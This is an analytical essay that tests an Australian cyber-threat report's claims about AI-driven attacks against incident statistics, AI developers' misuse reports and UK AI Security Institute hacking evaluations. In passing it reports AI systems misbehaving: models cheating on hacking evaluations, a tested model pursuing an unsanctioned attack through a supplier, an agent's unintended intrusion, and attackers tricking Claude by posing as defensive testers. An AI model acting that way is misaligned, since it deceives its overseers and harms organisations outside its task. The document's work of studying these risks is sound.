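ASD's admission that AI has "not introduced new cyber threats" is compatible with Marles's description of the threat as unprecedented. ASD was writing about kinds of attack, and Marles was writing about how many attacks there were, how fast they came and how well attackers carried them out. The Queenslander made a similar distinction. It reported that attackers' methods had largely stayed the same, with stolen usernames and passwords still among their main tools, but that AI had greatly increased how fast criminals could gather and use information.

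Phishing shows how both statements can be true. Eve, the hypothetical criminal in ASD's 2023–24 edition, wants passwords from people who work in payroll. Without AI, she has two options, illustrated here with invented numbers. She can send one crude email about a full mailbox to 10,000 people. If one person in 1,000 falls for it, she gets ten passwords. Or she can look up each target's manager, employer and current projects, and write a personal message that mentions them. At half an hour per person, she can send 80 messages in a 40-hour week. If one in 20 works, she gets four passwords.

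For most of the history of phishing, criminals like Eve had to choose between reaching many people and being convincing. A model that does the research and writing mostly removes the need to choose. Eve can now send 10,000 personal messages in the week, and if one in 20 succeeds, she gets 500 passwords. In practice she would get fewer, because email filters would block some messages and staff would warn each other. But even a tenth of that, 50 passwords, would be far more than either of her old methods got her.

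An attacker still sends a deceptive email, the victim still types a password into a false login page, and an investigator would still record the result as phishing. The scale and the choice of victim have changed. When a convincing email took half an hour to write, it was worth sending only to someone with access to a lot of money or secrets. Now that writing one takes almost no effort, even the bookkeeper of a small plumbing firm is worth targeting.

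The example also shows why ASD could call the threats familiar and still want people to act differently. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, or phoning to check changed bank details, still helps against Eve. The old advice to look out for bad spelling no longer helps, because the model spells correctly.

The same reasoning applies to software flaws. Monthly updates protect a hospital if attackers usually need six weeks to write an exploit, but not if they need three days. Greater speed alone can make a tolerable practice dangerous, even if attackers use no new techniques.

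"Sophistication" is the hardest of Marles's three words to reconcile with ASD's admission. The two texts conflict if it means attacks that nobody could carry out before, but not if it means better execution, such as a phishing email that mentions the right project in fluent English. ASD's examples, as EconoTimes relayed them, favour the milder meaning because they are all tasks that skilled people already did.

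ASD's sentence conflicts more directly with Marles's statement that "new threats have emerged" from AI agents. Most likely they meant different things. ASD's sentence makes sense as a description of what criminals and spies did with AI in 2025–26, whereas Marles was referring to systems that caused trouble nobody intended. An intrusion that nobody intended does seem new, and OpenAI said so in its apology. But the agent still got in through a flaw in a website, as human hackers have done for decades. Whether that counts as a new threat depends on whether a threat is defined by who acts and why, or by the method. The distinction matters in practice because the defence against the method is an old one, while Australian law had not yet settled who is responsible for an agent that oversteps.

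### Hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea

ASD wrote that state-sponsored actors continued to target Australian organisations, mainly to obtain sensitive or non-public information. Their targets included government networks, critical infrastructure, private businesses and individuals. According to EconoTimes, the report also said that these actors seek to keep their access for possible use in a crisis. For example, hackers may break into a water utility and do nothing visible so that they can disrupt it later, during a war or a standoff. A year without visible activity therefore doesn't prove that a network is free of intruders.

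According to The Straits Times, ASD also named China, Russia and North Korea as countries whose hackers had recently targeted Australia "or its allies". That wording does not establish that all three had attacked Australia during the year, and the story gives no number of attacks for any of them.

ASD linked AI to state-sponsored hackers only as a group, alongside criminals, in its claim about attacks on a greater scale. Neither the passages quoted in The Straits Times nor the summary in EconoTimes ties a particular operation by China, Russia or North Korea to AI. Readers could easily assume such a link because the named countries and the warning about AI appear in the same story. ASD might have evidence of one that it cannot publish. It would be surprising if well-funded intelligence services had ignored a tool that criminals were using, but that is an inference about their intentions.

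AI probably also benefits the two groups differently. A state service already employs people who can find flaws and combine them, so lowering the skill required matters less to it than to an amateur. It has more to gain from scale, because the same staff could study many more targets. ASD's general claims about AI cover both uses, so they are a poor guide to how much any one country has gained.

### Benefits, and remarks to the press

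The report presented AI as an opportunity as well as a danger. In the foreword, according to Xinhua, Marles wrote that Australia had to weigh AI's potential benefits against its risks to adopt the technology successfully. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) put it more strongly, listing as its first key action on the report's main page that organisations "must embrace AI to improve resilience" while preparing for adversaries' use of it. This went further than ASD's advice a year earlier, which was that businesses adding AI to their systems should take a safe and secure approach.

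According to The Straits Times, ASD used some AI tools to compile the report, so it followed its own advice to some extent. The newspaper does not name the tools or the tasks. Using a model to shorten a paragraph carries little risk if an editor reads the result, but using one to classify incidents could affect the totals. There is no sign that ASD used AI to classify incidents.

Bradshaw's comments were similar to the report but more explicit about the consequences. She said that AI offered "enormous opportunities" but also helped attackers, and that the shift "will only accelerate". She also argued that organisations would have to put security ahead of keeping their systems available, because new AI models were discovering more vulnerabilities and "the prospect of compromise has increased". She reasoned that more discoveries mean more patches, and that installing a patch often means taking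 a system offline. On this view, the public will notice AI's effect on cyber security partly through more frequent service interruptions, even when no attacker gets in.

The Queenslander also reported that Australian authorities and their Five Eyes partners were constantly testing new frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had a reputation for finding and exploiting software flaws exceptionally fast. This testing may be one basis for the agency's confidence. It is good evidence of what a skilled user can do with a model, but the claim about the past year also depends on how many criminals have access to a model that good and what they have done with it, which tests can't show.

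Marles spoke more plainly to reporters than he did in the foreword. "AI is here and it's real. People need to engage," he said, adding that there was "no turning the clock back". He said malicious actors were using AI to find vulnerabilities, and he urged Australians to update their computers and "harden their systems", which means removing or locking anything an attacker could use and the owner doesn't need. He did not repeat the word "unprecedented" in the remarks quoted by The Straits Times. His claim there about attackers is the easiest part of his warning to accept, because it requires only that some of them were using AI to look for vulnerabilities and makes no comparison with earlier years.

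## The report's figures and case studies, and what they show about AI

ASD's figures for 2025–26 are a partial test of Marles's claim that AI had given attackers new scale, speed and sophistication. The ACSC responded to 1,524 cyber security incidents, 271 more than the year before. According to Martin, ASD wrote that the increase "likely" reflected better awareness of cyber security and a better "reporting culture". Its explanation did not mention AI. Organisations may simply have reported more of the attacks they suffered. EconoTimes adds that ASD did not measure how much better awareness or the better reporting culture contributed.

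The 2024–25 figures in this table come from the Australian Signals Directorate's edition for that year. Most of the 2025–26 figures come from Xinhua, and the rest from EconoTimes, The Queenslander and ASD's release notice. The row for smaller organisations was calculated by subtraction, and two of the approximate figures, 165 and 80, were calculated from percentages reported by EconoTimes.

| Measure | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
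| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All incidents | 1,253 | 1,524 | up 21.6% |
| Incidents at federal agencies or regulated critical infrastructure | 461 | 576 | up 24.9% |
| Incidents at state governments, universities, large organisations or supply chains | 352 | 383 | up 8.8% |
| Incidents at national security bodies or systems of national significance | 50 | 23 | down 54% |
| Incidents at smaller organisations, schools and councils, or affecting the public | 390 | 542 | up 39% |
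| Extensive compromises | 26 | 40 | up 54% |
| Incidents that stopped essential systems | 0 | 0 | no change |
| Incidents involving critical infrastructure | about 165 | 154 | down nearly 7% |
| Denial-of-service incidents | more than 200 | about 80 | down more than 60% |
| Incidents that followed a notification | known only for some types | 362 | unknown |
| Notifications | more than 1,700 | more than 4,400 | up "almost 80%", according to ASD |
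| Cybercrime reports | about 84,700 | about 82,000 | down 3% |
| Average loss reported by medium-sized businesses | A$97,200 | A$141,300 | up 45% |

ASD changed how it classified some incidents in 2025–26, which limits comparisons in certain categories. The total should be unaffected, because moving an incident from one category to another doesn't change it.

### Where the rise came from

More than half of the rise, 152 incidents out of 271, came from smaller organisations, schools, local councils and members of the public. An effect of AI on phishing would probably show up here, since easily written, convincing messages make small targets like the plumbing firm's bookkeeper worth an attacker's time. But the increase could also be because ASD told far more organisations about intrusions in 2025–26 than before, and small organisations are the least likely to notice an intrusion on their own.

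Federal agencies probably account for most of the rest. The category that combines them with regulated critical infrastructure grew by 115 incidents, while incidents involving critical infrastructure fell slightly. Agencies have been selective about what they report. iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD* found that only 35% of federal entities reported at least half of the incidents they observed in 2024–25, up from 32% the year before. In 2024–25, 334 of the 461 incidents in the combined category were low-level attacks that failed, the kind a busy security team can easily leave unreported.

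Suppose one department sees 200 such attempts every year (the numbers are invented). It reports 40 in the first year and 100 in the second, after a new head of security tells staff to report more. ASD's count rises by 60, more than half of the recorded increase of 115, although the attackers have done nothing different. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2025–26, but a few such departments would be enough to produce the whole increase.

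Incidents at national security bodies and systems of national significance fell from 50 to 23. Foreign intelligence services are most interested in these targets, so the fall is evidence against the idea that AI was making those services more active. The evidence is weak, because 40 of the 50 incidents in 2024–25 were failed low-level attacks and the count excludes skilled intruders who go undetected.

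Denial of service is a somewhat better test, because ASD wrote in its 2024–25 edition that AI was making such attacks easier. The following year the number fell from more than 200 to about 80, although the AI models available to attackers had improved. Something else therefore affected the numbers more than any help AI gave. The fall also hides growth in other incidents, which rose by more than a third, from about 1,050 to about 1,440.

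The Queenslander reports that incidents have risen by 36% in five years, which implies a starting point of about 1,120. ASD recorded about 1,130 in 2023–24, so nearly all of the net growth came in the last two years. AI models improved greatly in that time, but ASD also began sending many more warnings, and larger businesses became legally required to report ransomware payments. Annual totals don't show how much of the growth came from each change. Monthly counts also vary widely. In 2024–25 they ranged from 69 in December to 143 in July, and the July count was higher than the 2025–26 monthly average of 127.

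Cybercrime reports fell by about 3% for the second year in a row. Many of them concern fraud, so the fall is some evidence, though weak, that AI has not made criminals much more productive. ASD believes that most cybercrime goes unreported, and a small change in the share of victims who report it could hide a large change in crime. If one victim in ten files a report, 82,000 reports mean 820,000 crimes. If only one in twelve does, they mean 984,000, or 20% more.

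This explanation is hard to reconcile with ASD's view that a better reporting culture raised the number of incidents. If everyone had become more willing to report, fewer cybercrime reports would suggest less crime. Both explanations can be true if willingness to report rose mainly among organisations with security staff, who deal with the ACSC directly, and not among the households and small traders who fill in the ReportCyber form. ASD's view would then explain the growth at federal agencies better than the growth among the smallest victims.

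### Speed, severity and money

The report's main measurement of speed is a typical time to exploit of up to two weeks. EconoTimes, which relayed the figure, gives no equivalent for an earlier year, so this one can't show that attackers got faster. The figure also depends on which vulnerabilities the agency tracked. Most flaws never feature in a known attack, and an average that leaves them out will look short in any year.

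At the other extreme, attackers in 2025–26 exploited a flaw that had been public since 2008. AI could help someone find the last few machines that still have such a flaw, but an attacker needs little help to exploit it after 18 years.

The number of extensive compromises rose from 26 to 40, which supports Marles's word "sophistication" more than any of the year's other figures. An extensive compromise is the second-highest level of effect in ASD's grid, and failed phishing emails don't count as one. Only one of the 40 affected a federal agency or critical infrastructure, and it was apparently the year's only C2 incident, compared with two the year before. The growth was therefore among less prominent victims, where the count rose from 24 to 39.

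However, small counts vary a lot by chance. If extensive compromises happened independently and at a steady rate, two successive years would differ by 14 or more about one time in ten. They aren't independent, because one criminal group can use one flaw to cause several, so chance could easily produce a larger gap. ASD also discovers many serious incidents itself and then tells the victim, so its own activity affects the count.

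Medium-sized businesses that reported a cybercrime put their average losses at A$141,300, up 45%. The Queenslander reports ASD's explanation that smaller companies can't afford the senior technology executives who protect large ones. That might explain why medium-sized businesses fared worse than large ones, but it is less convincing for the rise, because they presumably lacked such executives the year before too.

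AI might explain the change better if it let criminals write more believable false invoices, but the average varies too much from year to year to show this. It was A$97,203 in 2022–23, A$62,870 in 2023–24 and A$97,166 in 2024–25. The average for large businesses more than tripled in 2024–25, to A$202,700. ASD warned at the time that few large businesses had filed reports, so a handful of very costly cases could have moved the average. An average can also rise because people with small losses stop reporting them.

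### How many warnings ASD sent

In its release notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) counted over 4,400 notifications for the year, "almost an 80% increase on last year". According to Martin, more than 2,200 were individual warnings, and group warnings went to more than 2,100 entities. ASD therefore seems to count each recipient of a group warning separately, so the cPanel alert to 340 organisations would have added 340 to the total. More than 1,100 of the warnings drew on declassified intelligence.

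The reported 80% rise in notifications, to 4,400, doesn't match what ASD published a year earlier. It implies about 2,450 notifications in 2024–25, but ASD wrote in that year's edition that it had notified entities "more than 1,700 times", an 83% increase on the year before. Measured from 1,700, the rise to 4,400 is about 160%.

ASD most likely recalculated the earlier year's figure by a new method. If the 1,700 left out about 750 organisations that had received group warnings, the base would be 2,450. But another group of notices makes this uncertain. In 2024–25 ASD also sent about 2,160 organisations a total of about 11,000 notices of indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion such as a connection to a server that criminals are known to use. ASD listed these notices separately. Adding those organisations, counted once each, to the 1,700 gives a base of 3,860 and a rise of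 14%. If the 1,700 were all individual warnings, the fair comparison is with the 2,200 individual warnings of 2025–26, a rise of about 29%.

None of these combinations produces ASD's figure, and the release notice doesn't mention a revision, so the difference remains unexplained. ASD clearly sent more warnings than before, but outsiders can't tell how many more.

The effect of the warnings is also unclear. Martin notes that ASD did not say how many attacks they prevented or how many recipients acted on them. Some recipients may not believe them, and ASD advises anyone who doubts that a call is genuine to ring its hotline and quote a reference number. In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Recorded Future News, which publishes The Record, that some organisations took its warnings for scams. Others got the warning after the ransomware had run. The British agency tipped off only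 about 2% of the organisations it had detected under attack.

### Warnings that uncover incidents

Warnings can prevent incidents, but they can also raise the incident count by revealing intrusions that have already happened and might otherwise never have been recorded. For example, a company might learn from ASD that its login details are for sale, check its records and find an intruder who has been there for a month. When it reports this to the ACSC, as ASD had asked it to, the year's count goes up by one.

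ASD says its tip-offs helped victims identify more than 360 incidents in 2025–26 (362, according to EconoTimes). That is nearly a quarter of all incidents, and more than the increase of 271 from the year before. The share of that increase explained by tip-offs depends on how many incidents they uncovered the previous year.

The 2024–25 edition gives only partial figures for how many incidents came to light because ASD had contacted the victim. ASD wrote that 39% of that year's 138 ransomware incidents (about 54) and 37% of the C3 incidents (about 37) did. About a third of C3 incidents involved ransomware, so the two groups overlap and their combined total is between 54 and 91. Less serious incidents would add an unknown number.

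If the full number for 2024–25 was 91, the warnings account for the entire increase, because incidents from all other sources would have been 1,162 in both years. If the number was higher, the warnings account for only part of the increase. The table gives the result under three assumptions.

| Assumption about 2024–25 | Incidents uncovered by warnings in 2024–25 | Part of the rise due to warnings | Change in all other incidents |
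| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings uncovered the same share of all incidents as in 2025–26 | 298 | 64 of 271 | up 22% |
| Incidents uncovered grew by 80%, ASD's figure for notifications | 201 | 161 of 271 | up 10% |
| Incidents uncovered grew in line with a rise from 1,700 to 4,400 notifications | 140 | 222 of 271 | up 4% |

The first assumption is the least plausible, because it implies that a large increase in warnings uncovered only slightly more incidents. Under the other two, incidents rose by between 4% and 10% from all other causes, including better reporting, more ordinary attacks and any effect of AI. These two assumptions may exaggerate the role of warnings. Group warnings are less specific than individual ones, so doubling their number may not double the discoveries, and some victims would eventually have found the intruder without ASD's help.

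ASD may have sent more warnings partly because there were more attacks to detect. If AI caused some of that increase, some of the incidents attributed to the warnings would be due to AI. But if ASD was reaching as few victims as its British counterpart did in 2023, it could raise its incident count for years just by contacting more of the organisations it already knew were under attack.

### Three cases

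The case studies include details missing from the totals, such as how the attackers got in and how the victims found out. Martin describes three, and nothing in his account shows that the attackers used AI.

The cPanel alert of May 2026 was the largest. More than 60 of its 340 recipients, or about one in six, had confirmed incidents. If the year's total counts each incident separately, they account for more than a fifth of the annual rise.

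Martin's account does not cover who found the cPanel flaws, who exploited them or what tools they used. It is reasonable to suspect AI, because that same month ASD told specialists that AI was speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities. But many websites depend on the same program, so one flaw can produce dozens of victims in a few weeks even if a person wrote the exploit by hand.

AI is a less likely explanation for the August 2025 attacks by Akira, a ransomware group. Several victims gave ASD technical evidence, all of which pointed to a known vulnerability in equipment made by SonicWall, a firewall manufacturer. ASD then searched for others at risk and found almost 1,000 devices that might be vulnerable and around 40 Australian organisations, many of which operate critical infrastructure. The agency says the attacks declined after it published an alert.

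Akira did not need an AI model to discover the vulnerability, because it was already known. The group might have used one to write code, choose victims or draft ransom notes, but nothing in Martin's account suggests it did. The decline is also hard to interpret, because criminals often move on once the easiest victims are gone. The case is good evidence for ASD's argument that reporting helps other people, since the agency identified the common cause only by comparing several victims' evidence.

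The last case is more interesting for AI because it involved imitation. Also in August 2025, callers rang a bank's help desk and twice pretended to be an employee in Melbourne. They knew the employee's staff ID number and used it to get colleagues' names, job titles and work phone numbers. These details could make an attacker's next call more convincing. The calls came from Hong Kong, and ASD did not identify the callers.

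The details suggest that the callers were human. They were "manipulative, confrontational, and aggressive", and the voices in the background sounded like a call centre. ASD had warned since 2024 that criminals might use AI to copy a voice from a recording, and a call to a help desk would be an obvious place to do it. But a help desk at a large bank is unlikely to recognise one employee's voice, so a stranger with the right ID number could probably succeed without imitation software. One of the callers could still have been using a program that changes a voice or suggests what to say next, but nobody has reported any sign of it.

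The bank reported the case to ASD after seeing media coverage of similar phone scams. Without that coverage, it might have dealt with the matter without telling ASD. The case is a clear example of the awareness that ASD thinks led to the year's rise in the figures.

Martin presents the August cases as examples of why victims should report attacks, and the cPanel case as an example of a useful warning. ASD did not choose them as a sample of the year's attacks, so they can't show that AI was rare in 2025–26. But the report's foreword called AI the defining force of the year, so ASD would have had strong reason to include a good case of an AI-assisted attack on an Australian organisation if it had one and had permission to publish it.

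### Why AI is hard to see from the victim's side

Martin objects that ASD provided no data directly linking AI to faster exploitation. The time-to-exploit figure that EconoTimes relayed does not show such a link, because it measures how fast attackers moved, not whether they used AI.

The best reply is that such data would be hard to collect even if AI were behind many attacks. In the earlier example of the faulty login page, the hospital's device would log the time, the sender's address and the overlong username, and the entry would look the same whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. The bookkeeper who receives a phishing email likewise sees only the finished text and can't reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

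Some attacks do show signs of AI use. An intruder who tries hundreds of different routes in a few minutes and adjusts after each failed attempt is probably not entering commands by hand. An investigator may also find a malicious program that contacts a commercial model for instructions, like the malware that Talos described in September. But hackers automated their tools long before language models existed, so speed alone is weak evidence of AI. A hacker who consults a model separately leaves no trace of the conversation on the victim's system.

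The Medicare breach was discovered only through OpenAI's records. But if a criminal runs a downloaded model on his own computer, no company will have records to search.

Intelligence agencies can also find out by intercepting hackers' messages or getting into the computers that hackers work from, where they might find the instructions somebody gave to a model. ASD declassified enough intelligence about some attackers to issue more than 1,100 warnings, but it did not say what that intelligence was. The agency may well have better grounds for its claims about AI than it has published.

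This reply mostly succeeds in defending ASD's good faith. If victims can't see an attacker's use of AI and spies can't talk about it, the lack of published data is only weak evidence against the claim. But readers still have only the agency's word as evidence for it. That word deserves some weight on whether attackers used AI at all, since intercepted messages could settle that. It deserves less weight on how much faster AI made them, because measuring that would require comparing many attacks that used AI with many that didn't.

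Secrecy is also only a partial excuse. Without naming a source or a victim, ASD could have published the number of investigated intrusions in which it found signs of AI. That number would be too low, because some attackers would have used AI without leaving signs of it, but ASD could repeat the count in the next edition to show readers whether it had grown.

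## Outside evidence on whether AI makes attacks faster and more numerous

Some of the evidence missing from ASD's report exists elsewhere. Companies that investigate break-ins measure how soon attackers exploit a new flaw. AI developers can read what hackers ask their models to do, which victims can't. A British government institute tests how well the models break into networks. These sources allow a partial check on Marles's claims about speed, scale and sophistication, though most of the evidence comes from outside Australia and some is from after June 2026.

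### Time to exploit

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, based on investigations in 2025. This widely quoted figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

The number can be negative because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before the software's maker has patched it. In the earlier example of the faulty login page, the first known attack came on 12 April, three days after the patch. If investigators later learned that a spy had been using the flaw since 2 April, the number would change from three days to minus seven.

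The result also depends on whether the count starts at disclosure or at the patch. If the researcher had announced the login flaw on 1 April, before the patch existed, the attack of 12 April would have come 11 days after disclosure but three days after the patch. The two dates are often but not always the same, and commentators differ on which one Mandiant uses. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) treats the older figures as the gap between disclosure and exploitation, whereas *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), by the security blogger xm4ch1ne, counts from the patch. ASD's typical figure of up to two weeks can't be compared directly with Mandiant's, because the two organisations may have tracked different flaws and treated zero-days differently.

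The yearly figures that xm4ch1ne compiled from Mandiant and Google show when the fall happened. The last column is calculated from them.

| Period | Time to exploit | Share of the total fall completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018–19 | 63 days | – |
| 2020 | 44 days | 27% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 44% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 83% |
| 2024 | −1 day | 91% |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | 100% |

AI can't explain much of this. More than four-fifths of the fall had happened by 2023, when language models were poor at hacking. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could reliably complete only hacking tasks that take a human expert about 16 minutes. Something other than AI had already made attackers much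 faster or investigators better at discovering early attacks.

The latest figures can also be misread, because a mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. In an invented example, attackers exploit eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 55 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, yet a company that always patches within four days avoids the attacks on eight of the ten. A mean of minus seven therefore doesn't establish that exploitation before a patch is now routine, as Suzu Labs concluded. xm4ch1ne describes the negative figures as medians, which would mean that attackers exploited at least half the flaws before the patch, but Google Cloud describes a mean.

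Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 vulnerability in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. At least two groups of attackers exploited it before Microsoft released patches in late July, and three more did so afterwards. The time to exploit was therefore negative, but prompt patching would still have kept out the three later groups.

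Once the average is below zero, it is a poor measure of the kind of speed that worries ASD. A model that turns a new patch into an exploit within minutes can cut the time for that flaw to nearly zero, but only attacks that begin before the patch can make it negative. The fall from minus one to minus seven therefore suggests that attackers used more zero-days, or used them for longer before anyone noticed. AI may have helped them find those flaws, but Mandiant's average doesn't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't.

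### Hackers' use of AI

Some of the best evidence that attackers use AI comes from Anthropic, which can examine the accounts of people who misuse its Claude models. In November 2025 the company published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that it called GTG-1002 and believed to be working for the Chinese state. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives the main numbers. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own, after the hackers deceived it by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security company.

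Some researchers urged caution because the findings lacked independent validation, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Only Anthropic had the full record of what Claude did, so nobody else could recalculate the share of the work done by AI. That share also depends on how the work is counted. If a person spends an hour choosing a target and approving a plan, and a model then runs 900 small commands, the model has done nearly all the steps but perhaps not the most important part. The criticism is fair, but it casts doubt on the percentage more than on the basic finding that a hacking group used an AI agent for most of the labour.

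Seven months later, Anthropic published a broader study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers sorted nearly 14,000 recorded activities using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the nature of the attacker, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm.

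Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to help develop tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move through a network after breaking in, which requires a model to respond to whatever it finds there. But the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Hackers were also apparently starting to use Claude for later stages of their attacks, since phishing-related requests fell by 8.6% while requests for finding user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%.

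Guru and colleagues also concluded that the number of hackers using AI was growing, but their data can't establish this. They selected the 832 accounts from a larger group of banned accounts because those had enough detail to analyse. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores. The data also exclude hackers who used another company's model or ran one on their own computers.

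By September 2026, Anthropic had written that the way of working it saw in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. CyberScoop reported that the cases included a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits.

In the largest espionage case, a group that Anthropic linked to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malicious software and, if so, reworked it. Outsiders can check more of this case than the 2025 one because Anthropic published technical traces of the group's activity and Microsoft had described the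 same method of theft in July.

Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then obtained login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

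Three hours leaves a defender little time to react, but Anthropic doesn't compare it with the time similar attacks take without AI. Skilled criminals could already move quickly once they had a valid login. Anthropic's claim that AI reduces the labour needed is stronger. It found individuals running campaigns against several victims that it judged would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It warned that these were its most notable cases, not typical ones. The attackers in the hacking cases all used weaker models than Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable.

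Governments have since reported AI-assisted attacks on themselves. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reported that the Commission detected an attack on 22 October, five days before ASD published its report. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". According to Politico, investigators identified the tool as ARTEX, a free AI hacking platform that the FBI says criminals and state-sponsored groups use. The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's payroll and other staff services for more than ten days.

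On 30 November, Canada announced a suspected AI-enabled attack on government networks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Canada Says Suspected AI-Enabled Cyberattack Hit Government Networks* (2026), officials had detected unauthorised activity over several weeks, and the foreign ministry had found a breach of its system for issuing export permits. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said many of the techniques and flaws in such attacks were well known, but "AI helps threat actors find and use them more quickly". ASD had written nearly the same thing a month earlier. Canadian ministers said only that the attackers "appear" to have used AI, and didn't publish their reasons for thinking so.

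The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) described the breach as part of a series that included attacks on the United States and Britain. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story, also listed a British government department among the recent victims of AI-assisted attacks. These cases are strong evidence that attackers use AI against well-defended targets. But a few prominent victims in two months don't show how many attacks there were in total, or how many there would have been without AI. The attacks also happened after the year covered by ASD's statistics.

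### Tests of hacking ability

Independent tests show more clearly what attackers could do with AI. AISI uses two main kinds. One gives a model a self-contained problem, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program. The other puts the model in a *cyber range*, a simulated company network where it must combine many steps without human help.

For the short problems, AISI estimates how long each would take a human expert, then calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth each year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend.

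These estimates are rough. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the problems, and only six would take an expert eight hours or more. The best models solved nearly all of those six, so the test could no longer measure their limits. AISI also restricted how much text a model could process, which makes the scores comparable but understates what a determined user could achieve. However, AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a high score may not always reflect the skill the test was designed to measure.

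The ranges show the same rapid improvement. According to LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, the best model in AISI's tests of early 2026 completed about 16 of the 32 steps on average in a range called The Last Ones, at about £65 per attempt. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in six of ten attempts. But the range's network was small and undefended, and its designers had deliberately left a way through it.

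AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range had stronger protections and no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run.

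The security company Irregular instead gave models real software and hardware. The table combines results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with those from AISI, including AISI scores reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Test | What the model faced | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's expert-level problems | Separate, self-contained problems | GPT-5.5 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% |
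| The Last Ones | Small, undefended network with a planted route | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A second undefended network | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Real software and hardware | GPT-6 Astra 63% of easy, 30% of medium, 39% of hard and no elite challenges |
| Zero Energy | Hardened network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

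Many headlines about Zero Energy reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, still very cheap for an intrusion into a hardened network. AISI was more impressed that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons not to treat the result as a prediction about real companies. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to attacks, so the test couldn't show whether a model would avoid detection. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. However, AISI called the result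 "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could probably do more than the test required.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did about twice as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the medium and hard challenges, but it failed most of them and solved none of the elite ones. It also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings may not match how hard the challenges are for models.

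AISI has also seen AI agents take sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. In October the institute published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack through a supplier. The episode resembles the threats from "model testing" that Marles described, but it involved a tester rather than a criminal.

Criminals usually have access to weaker models than AISI does. They can try to get around a public model's safeguards, or download an *open-weight* model, which they can run and alter themselves. AISI reported in July that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current lag holds, a downloadable model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities could appear in early 2027, though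 AISI cautioned that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

Marles's claim was about the past year, and no model completed The Last Ones until April 2026, more than nine months into ASD's reporting period. For most of 2025–26, hackers could use AI to do much of the work in an attack, as GTG-1002 did, but it probably couldn't carry out a whole intrusion on its own.

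### The British forecast

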